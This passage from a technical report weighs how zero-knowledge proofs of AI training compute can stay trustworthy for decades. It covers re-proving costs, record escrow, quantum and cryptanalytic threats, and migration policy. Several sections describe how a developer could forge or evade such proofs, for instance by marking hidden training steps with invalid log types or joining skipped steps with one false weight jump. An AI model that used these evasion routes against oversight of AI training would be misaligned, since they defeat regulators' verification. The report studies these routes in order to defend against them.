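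The repeated run may not match the original. Melissaris and colleagues note that floating-point results can vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding method, so there is no unique record of a run to check against. In a long training run, small differences can grow until the repeated run no longer matches the next checkpoint. The developer can avoid this by training with software that fixes the order and rounding of every operation, but it has to do so in 2027. A re-proving program could instead tolerate small differences, but that would also make cheating somewhat easier.

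Most provers also replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones. In ZKBoost, this changed the accuracy of the finished models by less than 1%, which is acceptable for showing that a method works. But if a court wanted to know whether a specific run produced a specific set of weights, the program would need to reproduce the original arithmetic, which would take more computation.

### The proving bill

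Re-proving a minimal claim is already practical. The counting program would read the log of a million entries, hash it, multiply a few numbers for each step and add up the results. Hashing 100 megabytes with SHA-256 should take several billion processor cycles. Babbush and colleagues proved a computation of that length with SP1, so this is feasible with existing general-purpose software. The developer doesn't need the training data or the checkpoints, as long as it committed to the log separately.

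Ruling out an invented log requires a program that checks every training step, which makes the proof very expensive. VeriLoRA, the best available guide, takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a step as to run it. If the same ratio applied to full training, which also updates all the original weights, the proof would take 6.25 billion chip-hours and cost $12.5 billion. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about seven years to produce it.

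This is still far below the RAND researchers' 500,000-fold slowdown, which assumes that proving each token takes 803 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives 803 seconds as the time to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. Proving each newly generated token separately would take a full pass every time, but training processes many tokens together. With a 1,000-fold slowdown, the earlier estimate of 120,000 years to prove a 90-day run falls to about 250 years.

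Checking the stored files takes little computation by comparison. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that one hash-based scheme takes 463 seconds on a high-end server to commit to about 1.1 gigabytes and prove a statement about it. At that rate, one server would take about eight days to process a 1.6-terabyte checkpoint, and 1,000 servers could process all the checkpoints in the same time.

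A developer that waits will probably pay less. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the $12.5 billion proof would cost about $200 million in 2042. If proof systems also become ten times as efficient, it would cost $20 million. Re-proving is also well suited to parallel computation, because the developer already knows how the run ended. Sun and colleagues designed zkDL to combine steps without following their original order, and Melissaris and colleagues check the trees of a finished model in parallel instead of rebuilding them one after another.

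Proving a random sample of steps would be much cheaper. Balan and colleagues describe two older systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that work this way. The developer could hash the model's state after every training step in 2027 and put the hashes in a Merkle tree. In 2042 an inspector would pick 1,000 of the million steps at random, and the developer would prove only those. At today's assumed prices this would cost $12.5 million, plus about half that to repeat the training from the nearest checkpoints. If 1% of the steps were false, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

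Sampling can easily miss a false claim about total compute, however. A developer that wants to hide 5 trillion tokens of training can leave out the hidden steps and join the two ends with a single false step, in which the weights jump. A sample of 1,000 steps would have only a 0.1% chance of including that false step. Inspectors could also limit how far the weights may move between two checkpoints, which would force the developer to spread the jump over many false steps. It isn't clear how tight this limit could be without excluding honest runs. Until this is known, inspectors should treat a sampled proof as weaker evidence for a compute total than for the use of a particular dataset throughout training.

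### Records that no longer exist

Suppose the developer goes bankrupt in 2035. A buyer may take the final model and leave the old checkpoints and logs on servers that nobody pays for. Or the buyer may get the records without the salt or the knowledge needed to use them. If a court asks for a new proof in 2042, there may be no one left who can prove the claim again.

The obvious remedy is *escrow*, in which the developer deposits an encrypted copy of the records with an independent custodian when it files its first proof. The encryption must resist quantum computers because the copy has to stay secret for decades. The developer could split the key among five institutions so that any three can recover it. The custodian could then prove the claim again even if the developer no longer existed.

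However, a custodian that does this would learn the developer's secrets, because whoever generates a proof can see the secret data, according to RISC Zero's documentation. The institutions would therefore have to generate the proof in a secure facility, like the trusted data centres that researchers have proposed for re-running parts of a declared training run. Developers will probably resist escrow for full records but may accept it for the log, which is only 100 megabytes and contains no weights or training texts. A small bond could pay for one hash-based proof of the logged total if the developer closes.

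The law may also require the developer to delete data, for example if a person has the right to have their data erased under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or if a court orders the developer to destroy texts it copied illegally. If the developer deletes a text and its salt but keeps the hash, the root of the Merkle tree stays the same, and the developer can still open all the other records. The minimal proof also remains possible, because the number of tokens in each batch is enough to recalculate the total under the rule of thumb.

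Deleting data harms a thorough proof more, because the developer can no longer prove the step that used the deleted text. Even a few missing steps are a problem, since a single false step can conceal a long stretch of training. The developer could prove the affected steps before it deletes the data. At $12,500 per step, this is affordable for a few requests, but 10,000 steps would cost $125 million. Balan and colleagues also review proofs of *unlearning*, which show that a developer has removed the influence of particular data from a model. A regulator that demands unlearning may not want the developer to keep 1,000 old checkpoints that still contain this influence.

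A treaty could create a sharper version of the same conflict by requiring a state to destroy a dangerous model. The later checkpoints are nearly as capable as the final model, so keeping them as a witness would defeat the purpose. The state would have to make its hash-based proofs before destroying the weights, even if nobody had raised a dispute. The parties would also need to agree beforehand on any tests of the model's abilities, because a proof like zkLLMPoT is impossible without the weights. The state could still keep the log, the hashes and the proofs, since nobody could rebuild the model from them.

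### Developers and states that prefer doubt

Some parties will be able to re-prove a claim but won't want to. Old training data may help the plaintiffs in a copyright case, so a company's lawyers may advise it to delete everything as soon as the law allows. A state that broke the limit gains even more from missing records. Once quantum computers make forgery possible, it can present a forged 2027 proof and say that a fire destroyed the witness. It also gains if other states lose their records, because its own failure to re-prove then looks normal.

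An inspectorate can make this harder by checking regularly that the records still exist. Each year it could choose 1,000 pieces of the Merkle tree at random and ask the developer to open them, or to prove in zero knowledge that it can. A developer that had lost 1% of the pieces would fail this test more than 99.99% of the time. The inspectorate would then learn of the loss within a year, perhaps before the cryptography is broken and while the developer can still get its original proof timestamped.

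A regime could also presume that a developer broke the limit if the developer discards the witness and then can't re-prove its claim. This is less fair the more often honest developers lose their records. Suppose that 10 out of 100 developers broke the limit and that none of them can re-prove. If 80% of the 90 honest developers can re-prove, 18 can't, so only 10 of the 28 developers without a new proof are violators. If a strict retention rule raises that 80% to 99%, only about one honest developer fails, and roughly nine out of ten developers without a new proof are violators. The presumption therefore needs the retention rule and the annual checks to be accurate.

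Existing law is more cautious. American federal courts may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Intent would be very hard to prove against a foreign state, so a treaty would probably need a presumption that applies regardless of intent, with exceptions for data that a law or the treaty required the state to delete. To use an exception, a state would have to show that it had notified the inspectorate and made any required proofs before deleting the data.

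The presumption should also apply only where re-proving is affordable. Otherwise, a rival could demand a $12.5 billion proof of every training step and treat a refusal as evidence that the claim was false. A reasonable rule would require every developer to re-prove the logged total at its own expense. A party that wants a thorough proof would pay for it and get a refund if the claim turned out to be false. If the original proof has a sound timestamp from before the break, the developer shouldn't have to re-prove the claim at all.

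## How durable hash-based proofs and proof software are

Re-proving an old claim is useful only if the new proof is sound, and a developer that avoids pairings from the start depends entirely on hash-based proofs. Those proofs avoid the quantum attack on pairings, but somebody could still find an ordinary mathematical weakness or a mistake in the software. Suppose the developer in the running example files a STARK in January 2027 and a tribunal examines it in 2057. The tribunal would have to ask what the proof's soundness depended on and whether any of it had failed in the 30 years since.

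### Where the soundness comes from

The prover commits to the encoded trace with a Merkle tree, so it cannot change the trace after learning which positions the verifier will check unless it can find two inputs with the same hash.

The verifier also needs a *low-degree test*. The encoding is a *Reed–Solomon code*, which treats k numbers as a polynomial of degree below k and lists its values at n points. The ratio k/n is the code's *rate*. The verifier can't read the whole table of values, so the test checks a few random positions to see whether the table is close to some such polynomial. If a false table differs from every such polynomial at half its positions, each query has a 1/2 chance of missing the errors, and 128 queries all miss with probability 2^−128.

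The most common test, FRI, shrinks the table before checking it by repeatedly combining two tables u and v into u + ζv, where ζ is a random number. Errors can cancel in this step. If u is off by 6 at some position and v is off by 3, then ζ = −2 removes the error. Only one value of ζ does this at each position, but the combined table might also be close to some unrelated polynomial. A *proximity gap* is a guarantee that this happens for very few values of ζ, and FRI "relies crucially" on such a guarantee, according to *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026).

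In a single-string proof, ζ and the query positions come from hashing everything the prover has sent so far, a method called the *Fiat–Shamir transform*. A forger can therefore keep altering its false table and hashing again until the new positions miss the errors. A proof has 100 bits of security if a forger needs about 2^100 attempts.

### What quantum search changes

Grover's quantum search algorithm finds one suitable input among 2^n in about 2^(n/2) steps. To forge a proof with 128-bit security, an attacker would need about 2^64 steps, which have to run one after another. A quantum circuit for SHA-256 uses roughly 50,000 Toffoli gates. At 15 microseconds per gate, each step would take three quarters of a second, and the search would take hundreds of billions of years. Splitting the search among a million machines would make it only a thousand times faster.

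Quantum computers could also find two inputs with the same 256-bit hash in about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, though only with an implausibly large quantum memory. A 384-bit hash would raise the quantum attack back to about 2^128 steps. This is why Renz, according to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, treats the quantum threat to STARKs as a gradual loss of security that larger parameters can restore.

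The theory of security against quantum forgers is not quite finished. Such a forger can query the hash function on many inputs in superposition, which the usual security proofs for Fiat–Shamir don't allow for. According to the same article, researchers have proven the properties that FRI needs to withstand such a forger but have only sketched the proof for RISC Zero's system. Someone also still has to show that deployed software follows the rules the theorems assume.

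### Conjectured and proven security

A bigger problem for hash-based proofs came from an unproven mathematical assumption. The number of queries a proof needs depends on how many errors a false table must contain. For years, designers assumed a higher number of errors than anyone had proven, which let them use fewer queries.

At a rate of 1/4, mathematicians had proven proximity gaps for tables with errors in up to half of their positions, which gives one bit of security per query. This limit is the *Johnson radius*, 1 − √R for a code of rate R. Under the strongest conjectures, the gaps held up to *capacity*, 1 − R, which is three quarters of the positions at this rate. Each query would then add almost two bits.

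| Rate | Queries | Security if gaps held up to capacity | Security up to the Johnson radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 64 | 128 bits | 64 bits |
| 1/4 | 128 | 256 bits | 128 bits |
| 1/16 | 64 | 256 bits | 128 bits |

The table shows that a designer who relied on the conjecture could use half as many queries. It leaves out smaller sources of error and *grinding*, which adds some bits of security by making each attempt at forgery require more computation.

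In November 2025, researchers disproved the strongest conjectures. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, a commentary from a firm that audits proof systems, lists six new papers. The negative results included counterexamples to the gaps just below capacity, and to a stricter version of the conjecture behind a newer low-degree test called WHIR. Kambiré (2026), in *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*, gave a detailed proof of a similar failure for codes whose arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime. That failure occurs about 1/log n below capacity, a distance that shrinks slowly as the table grows. These results matter in practice because several deployed systems set their parameters near capacity, as Fenzi and Sanso (2025) point out.

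This reduced the security that some products could claim, but it didn't affect the hash functions or the results up to the Johnson radius. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, Kadianakis (2025) writes that a system advertised at 100 bits might really have 80, which means a forger would need about a million times fewer attempts. Bitcoin's computers together perform very roughly 10^21 hashes a second. At that speed, 2^100 attempts would take 40 years, but 2^80 would take 20 minutes. A forger would need longer, because they couldn't use Bitcoin's specialised chips and each attempt takes more than one hash, but 80 bits is still too little for evidence that may have to last for decades.

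The Ethereum Foundation responded by asking teams to stop relying on conjectures. Kadianakis set targets of 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year, measured with a shared calculator. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) repeat both targets and want a security proof of each system's whole architecture by December, because each system combines many smaller proofs in its own way. Teams can reach the targets with more queries, a lower rate or a better low-degree test.

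### The results of autumn 2026

The theory improved a great deal within a year of the counterexamples. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* that over prime fields, where arithmetic works modulo a prime, only a manageable number of polynomials can lie close to any given table, even near capacity. Jeronimo (2026) extended their method in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* to prove proximity gaps at any fixed distance below capacity. This doesn't contradict the counterexamples, which get closer to capacity as the table grows. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) say in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* that AI tools helped solve both problems.

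This doesn't yet restore the 64-query proof in the table to 128 bits of security. Under Jeronimo's theorem, at most n^C of the q possible values of ζ are bad, where C depends on the distance from capacity. For a table with n = 2^20 positions and q = 2^128, the chance of a bad value would be at most 2^−108 if C were 1, which is comfortably small. If C were 7, the limit would be 2^140 bad values, more than the number of possible values, so the theorem would give no guarantee. Jeronimo doesn't claim practical constants, and the result leaves open how close to capacity a system can safely go.

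The choice of field matters too. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami, 2026) shows that over some fields built from a small prime such as 2, the number of nearby polynomials becomes very large just past the Johnson radius at some rates, including 1/4. The codes in the paper use every element of the field as an evaluation point, which a designer can avoid, and a long list of nearby polynomials isn't by itself a forged proof. But the result rules out a general theorem guaranteeing short lists beyond the Johnson radius for such fields, so designers who use them must justify any parameters past that radius separately.

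Deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security but reach this in full only if the conjectures hold, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). In August 2026 the foundation was still trying to close the gap between proven and conjectured security for one standard set of parameters. Participants in its open challenge use AI agents to raise the proven figure, and a computer checks every step of their proofs. The problem comes from *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026), which surveys what remains unproven.

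A live system can require more queries if its proofs turn out to be less secure than expected, but nobody can add queries to an archived proof. For proofs that must last a long time, a regulator should therefore count only the proven bits of security and require at least 128. Timestamps also help, since a proof timestamped in 2027 remains good evidence if nobody knew of the attack until 2040. They help somewhat less than with pairing-based proofs, because a mathematical attack may require only an idea, which is easier to keep secret than a large quantum computer. People can be fairly sure that nobody has such a computer in 2027. But IBM and the American National Security Agency knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, about 15 years before academics published it around 1990.

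### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked the Fiat–Shamir step, which derives the verifier's challenges by hashing, in proofs based on GKR. GKR is a protocol that applies sumcheck to a computation layer by layer. They wrote a program that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash itself, so it can work out the challenges in advance, and the prover can use this to pass the check with a false output. The attack works for any hash function. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it behaves identically on every input but lets the prover "prove" any output.

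The attack did not break the hash functions or FRI, and it requires that the prover be able to choose the program. In his short commentary *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting as theory but its circumstances "highly contrived", and he expects no practical attacks to follow from it.

That seems right if a regulator writes the counting program and every developer has to use it, but it is less reassuring if developers may submit their own faster versions. An inspector who compared a rigged version with the official one on test data would find no difference. A regime should therefore fix the exact program and not just what it computes. Designers can also choose a hash that takes more steps than the program can run. This is difficult when one proof has to check other proofs, as in a certificate for a whole training run, because the program then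 has to compute the hash to check them.

Simple mistakes in the same step have done more damage so far. Suppose the verifier checks that a + r × b = 20, where r is a challenge. If the software derives r from a alone, a prover that starts with a = 5 and gets r = 3 can pick b = 5 and pass. In March 2026 the security firm OtterSec disclosed faults of this kind in six proof systems by six different teams (*Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*). Trail of Bits had documented the same type of mistake in 2022. Most of the repairs took one or two lines of code, but the corrected software derives different challenges, so it rejects honest old proofs along with forged ones.

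### Hash functions designed for proofs

Many hash-based provers use Poseidon or its successor Poseidon2 because a program that checks other proofs has to recompute many hashes, and these hashes are easy to prove. Poseidon adds constants to a few numbers, raises them to a small power, mixes them, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. This simple arithmetic also gives attackers equations they can try to solve.

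The Ethereum Foundation has offered prizes for breaking weakened versions of Poseidon, and in 2025 cryptanalysts claimed several by breaking versions with fewer rounds than recommended. Each such attack reduces the safety margin, and designers can respond by adding rounds to the versions that new proofs use. Cryptanalysts have studied SHA-256 for much longer, since 2001, while Poseidon dates from 2019.

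If a hash function failed, there would probably be some warning, judging by older ones. Cryptanalysts published a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005, ten years after its release, and the first public collision (two files with the same hash) followed in 2017. Even then, nobody could find a second file that matched an existing one. A developer that committed to its records honestly in 2027 therefore couldn't replace them after a similar failure in 2050. A developer could cheat only if it had prepared two sets of records with the same hash in 2027, before the weakness was public.

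A hash failure would harm the proof more than the commitment, because a forger could build a new proof from scratch. A developer that wants a proof to last 30 years could reduce this risk by using SHA-256 or a similar function throughout, though proving would take more work.

### A forgery without a quantum computer

The clearest example of a forged proof so far is the one Trail of Bits made with Google's program in April 2026, without breaking a hash or using a quantum computer. The proof certified a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 11 fewer than the smaller of Google's designs, and no Toffoli gates.

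Google's program counts a circuit's gates while simulating it, but it did not check that each operation's code number was one of the 18 permitted. Given a carefully chosen invalid number, the program performed the operation but skipped the line that counts it. The forged circuit used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, and the program counted none of them. The program also let an operation use the same qubit as input and output. A forger could therefore erase a qubit, which no quantum circuit can do in that way, and save space by using ordinary logic.

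Nobody could have told from the forged string that it didn't represent a real advance. The proof software correctly proved that the faulty program had accepted the input. Google patched the program, and the company's scientific claims were unaffected.

A counting program for training could fail the same way if it ignored log entries whose type it didn't recognise. The developer whose run used 22 trillion tokens could mark the steps for 12 trillion of them with an invalid type and prove a total of 6 × 10^24 operations instead of 1.32 × 10^25. The developer could prove this false total with a STARK as easily as with Groth16. A timestamp from 2027 would show that the proof existed by then, but it wouldn't rule out this cheating, because the program had the fault from the start.

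Pressure to reduce proving work encourages such faults. Trail of Bits presumes that Google's programmers had turned off some safety checks for this reason. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for proofs about neural networks that removes checks the rest of the program makes unnecessary, which cuts proving time by a third on average. Doing this by hand is risky because two checks can each be unnecessary only as long as the other stays. For example, if x + y = 10 and both numbers must lie between 0 and 10, either range check can be removed safely, but removing both would let x = 50 and y = −40 pass.

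Faults can also stay hidden for years. In May 2026 a researcher found that Zcash's Orchard protocol had been missing a constraint since 2022, which could have let people create counterfeit coins. Because Orchard payments are private, nobody can tell from the blockchain whether anyone did. Inspectors who rely on proofs about training would have the same problem, because the zero-knowledge property that protects trade secrets would also hide an exploit.

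Keeping the witness makes a repair possible. If the inspectorate discovers the fault in 2034, it can correct the counting program and require all developers to run it on the records behind their 2027 hashes. An honest developer gets the same total as before. The developer with 22 trillion tokens can't remove the invalid entries without changing the hash, so the corrected program either counts them or rejects the log. Google was able to repair its own proof because it still had the secret circuits.

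### Which failures are likely, and which can be repaired

The table compares the main ways somebody could forge a proof about a 2027 training run. The quantum estimate comes from a forecast, while the other likelihoods are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Source of forgery | Proofs at risk | Likelihood by 2047 | Does a timestamp from 2027 help? | Repair for an old claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
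| Quantum computer finds the trapdoor | Pairing-based | 77% on the survey-based curve | Yes | New hash-based proof from the records |
| Fault in the counting program | Both kinds | High for a long program, much lower for a short one that many people have reviewed | No | Corrected program, run on the records |
| Fault in the proof software | Both kinds | High while the software is young | No | New proof from the records with corrected software |
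| Better attack on the low-degree test | Hash-based | High if security relies on conjectures, very low if it is proven | Mostly | New proof with more queries |
| Failure of the proof's hash function | Hash-based | Low for SHA-256, harder to judge for Poseidon | Mostly | New proof with another hash, if the records' own hash still binds |

In the first few years, software faults are the more pressing danger. The survey-based curve gives about a 6% chance that a suitable quantum computer exists by the start of 2029, while OtterSec found exploitable faults in six proof systems in a single investigation. Exploiting a software fault also takes fewer resources than building a quantum computer. Trail of Bits needed about two weeks to do it after Google published its proof, and a developer with a few good engineers could do the same.

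Switching to hash-based proofs removes the risk in the first row of the table but not those in the second and third, which may grow for a while if the new software is less mature. A regulator can reduce both by keeping the counting program short and by asking for two proofs of the same total, made with separately written programs and different proof software, so that a forger would need a fault in each. When someone finds a serious fault, the regulator should require new proofs within months, because the records that could expose a false claim may not survive much longer.

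## What it costs to switch later or to start with hash-based proofs

Suppose a treaty on AI training accepts Groth16 proofs from January 2027, but requires all new proofs to be hash-based after the end of 2029 because by then someone is too likely to have a secret quantum computer. The parties could avoid this switch by requiring hash-based proofs from the first day, though they would depend on newer software. To choose, they need to know how much work the switch takes, how much more a hash-based proof costs, and how many old claims people are likely to dispute.

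### What has to change

NIST (2025) defines *crypto agility* as the ability to replace algorithms in protocols, software, hardware, firmware and infrastructure while keeping systems running. For a verification regime, the first component to consider is the counting program. Another prover may be able to run it with few changes if programmers wrote it in an ordinary language for general-purpose proof software, but they will have to rewrite it if they built it by hand as a Groth16 circuit.

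The regime also needs new verification keys and verifier software, and each state will probably want to write its own verifier or at least inspect the one it uses. Independent reviewers have to examine all of this. Any device that checks proofs needs an update or a replacement, and the parties have to amend the annex that names the accepted proof system.

No verification regime has done this yet, so the times in the table are rough judgements from comparable cases.

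| What changes | Comparable case | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting program | Rewriting and testing a short but critical program | 3–12 months |
| Keys | Ethereum's KZG setup ceremony took about seven months in 2023, but hash-based systems need no ceremony | Weeks |
| Verifier software and security review | Ethereum's prover teams got a year, to December 2026, to reach 128 bits of proven security | 1–2 years |
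| Devices | American agencies have five and a half years, from June 2026, to replace signatures in priority systems | 3–6 years |
| Treaty annex | The Chemical Weapons Convention's first change to its list of chemicals took from October 2018 to June 2020 | About 20 months |

The annex could take far longer if the treaty has no simplified procedure for technical changes. States adopted an amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 2005, but it did not enter into force until 2016.

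Some of the work can overlap, but the parties can hardly name a new proof system before reviewers have examined it. An 18-month review followed by 20 months of treaty procedure already takes more than three years. To switch by the end of 2029, the parties would have to start the work before the regime accepted its first proof. They could avoid most of the legal delay by naming both systems in the original annex, with an expiry date for the pairing-based one.

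### Ethereum's move away from KZG

Ethereum is the best public example of such a switch. It uses KZG commitments for *blobs*, large packages of data that participants check by sampling a few pieces instead of downloading everything. KZG-based blobs went live in March 2024. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026), a September statement of priorities, sets a target of making the whole base protocol quantum-resistant by December 2029. It plans for a quantum break as early as 2030, a date it calls deliberately aggressive because most credible estimates are later.

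To be fully ready for quantum computers, Ethereum needs five network upgrades after the one planned for December 2026. Developers have to complete one every 7.2 months to finish by December 2029. They completed four in the 39 months between September 2022 and December 2025, or about one every ten months, and at that pace they would finish around January 2031. A fallback that takes only three upgrades would keep Ethereum running if quantum computers broke its current cryptography, but with weaker guarantees. Researchers are still working out how much weaker.

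The Ethereum Foundation's 2029 deadline may also move earlier. According to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team, calls AI a 'more urgent risk'* (2026), the researcher Justin Drake has proposed December 2028, and Ethlabs, a nonprofit that former foundation researchers set up, has proposed 2027. The foundation is keeping its deadline until a review in January 2027. Whichever date it chooses, users would still have to move their accounts afterwards, which the foundation's *Post-Quantum Ethereum* says is expected to take additional years.

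Coratger, Wambsgans and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* that the participants who run the network will register quantum-safe keys first and start signing with them several upgrades later. An AI regime could usefully copy this order by having developers file hash-based proofs as a trial well before the switch, alongside the pairing-based proofs that officially count.

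Replacing the commitments is hard because Ethereum relies on several properties of KZG. If participants lose some pieces of a blob, for example, others can reconstruct and resend them, and the pieces still match the commitment. Meng, Wagner and colleagues, in *LeanDA*, ruled out two existing quantum-safe schemes because they lack this property. Their prototype uses Merkle trees plus a hash-based proof that the builder encoded the data correctly. On a desktop computer, it handles about 620 KiB of data per second in a model that leaves out network delays. The long-term goal in the Ethereum Foundation's *strawmap* is 1 gigabyte per second, over 1,500 times as much, although many machines could eventually share the proving.

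An AI regime could come to depend on KZG in a similar way. KZG commitments can be added, so if a developer commits to the logs of two data centres as 30G and 12G, anyone can compute 42G, which commits to the position-by-position total of the logs. Inspectors might build their procedures around this shortcut. Hash commitments can't be added this way, so after the switch the developer would have to make a separate proof for each total.

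### Official deadlines

Governments and companies have set many dates for leaving quantum-vulnerable cryptography, but they chose those dates with encryption and signatures in mind. NIST's draft plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), covers digital signatures and key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on an encryption key. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publication list still showed the plan as a draft in the summer of 2026.

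A US executive order of 22 June 2026 requires important federal systems to switch to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (Digital Watch, *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*). The earlier government-wide target was 2035, and national security systems follow a separate timetable (The Hacker News, 2026).

| Timetable | Main dates | Does it cover succinct proofs? |
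|---|---|---|
| NIST draft plan, IR 8547 | Vulnerable algorithms leave NIST's standards by 2035 | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Key establishment by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | No |
| CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems | New equipment from January 2027, full transition by 2035 | No |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Find vulnerable systems by 2028, switch the most important by 2031 and the rest by 2035 | Not by name |
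| EU roadmap | Start by end of 2026, high-risk uses by end of 2030, as many others as feasible by 2035 | Not by name |
| Google | 2029 | Not by name |
| Ethereum Foundation | December 2029 | Yes, for the base protocol; applications have to replace their own proofs |

NIST has no standard for succinct proofs and has never approved the curves BN254 and BLS12-381, so it has no approval to withdraw. A regime that waits for an official end date for Groth16 may never get one. The parties therefore have to set an end date in their own rules.

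The official deadlines do apply to the cryptography around the proofs, such as the signatures on timestamps and software updates. An inspectorate that buys equipment that uses this cryptography from ordinary suppliers will probably get quantum-safe versions by about 2030 without asking for them.

### Size and checking time

A Groth16 proof on BLS12-381 is 192 bytes. A hash-based proof is much larger because the prover has to open the encoded trace at many positions. If the trace has about a million positions, each opening needs a path of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. With 128 queries, the paths alone total 82 kilobytes, and the later rounds of the low-degree test add more. Kadianakis set targets for Ethereum's prover teams that capped final proofs at 600 KiB in May 2026 and 300 KiB in December. A 300 KiB proof is 1,600 times the size of the Groth16 proof.

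The difference in checking time is small, and an inspector using a laptop wouldn't notice a delay with either kind of proof. An ordinary computer checks a Groth16 proof in a few milliseconds. The 2024 paper on WHIR, the newer low-degree test, reports that the test's verifier typically takes a few hundred microseconds, though that is only part of checking a full proof.

Large proofs are expensive on blockchains because thousands of computers download and process the same data. Ethereum charges for this in units called gas. Its fee for the pairing check in a typical Groth16 verification is 181,000 gas. Ethereum charges data-heavy transactions up to 40 gas per byte, so submitting a 300 KiB proof would cost up to about 12 million gas, not including the cost of verifying it.

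Signatures have the same problem. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Maps Out Quantum Risks as Ethereum Foundation Unveils 'Strawmap'* gives Buterin's figures of roughly 200,000 gas to verify a hash-based signature and 3,000 for an elliptic-curve one. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Foundation Isn't Waiting for Quantum Computers to Become a Threat* describes a warning from securities regulators that quantum-safe signatures reportedly cut throughput by around 90% on a test version of the Solana blockchain. Raising bandwidth requirements can also cause political problems. Babbush and colleagues recall that past proposals to do so for Bitcoin led to splits in the network.

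The larger size of hash-based proofs matters little to an inspectorate. If it receives 100 of them a year at 300 KiB each, it has to store about 30 megabytes, less than a third of the 100-megabyte log behind a single proof. The main advantage of pairing-based proofs, their compactness, is therefore of almost no value to an AI treaty. That compactness explains why blockchain developers adopted them and why so much of the available software produces them.

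Small devices are an exception. A regulator might require AI chips to check a proof of permission before they run a large workload, and the security controller on a chip may have only tens of kilobytes of memory. The controller could read a 300 KiB proof in pieces, but that would require more complicated code and a suitable connection. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, warns of similar difficulties with larger signatures where bandwidth is scarce, as in GPS and communication between vehicles.

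A verifier inside a chip is also hard to replace. If the manufacturer fixed the code permanently, the chip itself has to be replaced. If the chip accepts updates signed with an elliptic-curve signature, somebody with a quantum computer could sign an update that makes it accept any proof. Manufacturers therefore have to switch the update signatures before quantum computers can forge them, whichever proofs the chip checks. In a simpler design, the inspectorate checks the proof on an ordinary computer and sends the chip a short approval with a quantum-safe signature. NIST's ML-DSA-44 signatures are 2,420 bytes, which even a small controller can handle. The states then have to trust the inspectorate not to sign false approvals, but requiring a joint signature from both sides would reduce that risk.

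### Four policies on one example

This example compares the costs using invented prices and dispute counts. A regime receives 300 proofs of logged compute totals between 2027 and 2029 and switches to hash-based proofs at the start of 2030. For simplicity, developers make all 300 proofs in mid-2028, and any disputes come 15 years later, in mid-2043.

| Item | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of a hash-based proof | $20,000 each, or $6 million in total |
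| Switching the regime to another proof system | $20 million |
| Timestamp with renewals | $1,000 per proof, or $0.3 million in total |
| Keeping the witness for 15 years, with annual checks | $10,000 per proof, or $3 million in total |
| Disputes about the original claim | 15 |
| Disputes that raise a new question | 5 |
| Cost of each dispute that the evidence can't settle | $2 million |
| Proving one disputed claim again | $50,000 |

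On the survey-based curve, the chance of a break is about 5% by mid-2028 and 69% by mid-2043. Without timestamps, the 69% chance applies to the 15 disputes about original claims, and the expected loss is $21 million. With timestamps, only the 5% chance applies, and the expected loss falls to $1.4 million. The five new questions cost $10 million unless the developers still have their records, because nobody can answer them from the old proofs.

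| Policy | Precautions and extra proving | Switching | Disputes | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based proofs alone | 0 | $20 million | $31 million | $51 million |
| Pairing-based, with timestamps | $0.3 million | $20 million | $11 million | $32 million |
| Pairing-based, with timestamps and a retained witness | $3.3 million | $20 million | $0.3 million | $24 million |
| Hash-based from the start | $6 million | 0 | $10 million | $16 million |

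Timestamps are by far the best value, since spending $300,000 on them saves about $19 million. Starting with hash-based proofs is cheapest overall at $16 million, but $10 million of that is for questions that can't be answered with them. Adding timestamps and a retained witness would bring the total down to about $10 million. The example optimistically assumes that nobody finds a way to forge the hash-based proofs and that every retained witness is still usable in 2043.

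### When starting with hash-based proofs is cheaper

The comparison doesn't depend on these particular prices. Let n be the number of proofs made before the switch and x the extra cost of making each one hash-based. Starting with hash-based proofs then costs n × x more. If only a break would force the regime to switch, starting with pairing-based proofs leads to an expected cost of p × (M + R + L), where p is the chance of a break while people still rely on the proofs, M is the cost of switching, R is the cost of re-proving claims and L is the cost of lost evidence. Hash-based proofs are the cheaper start if

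n × x < p × (M + R + L).

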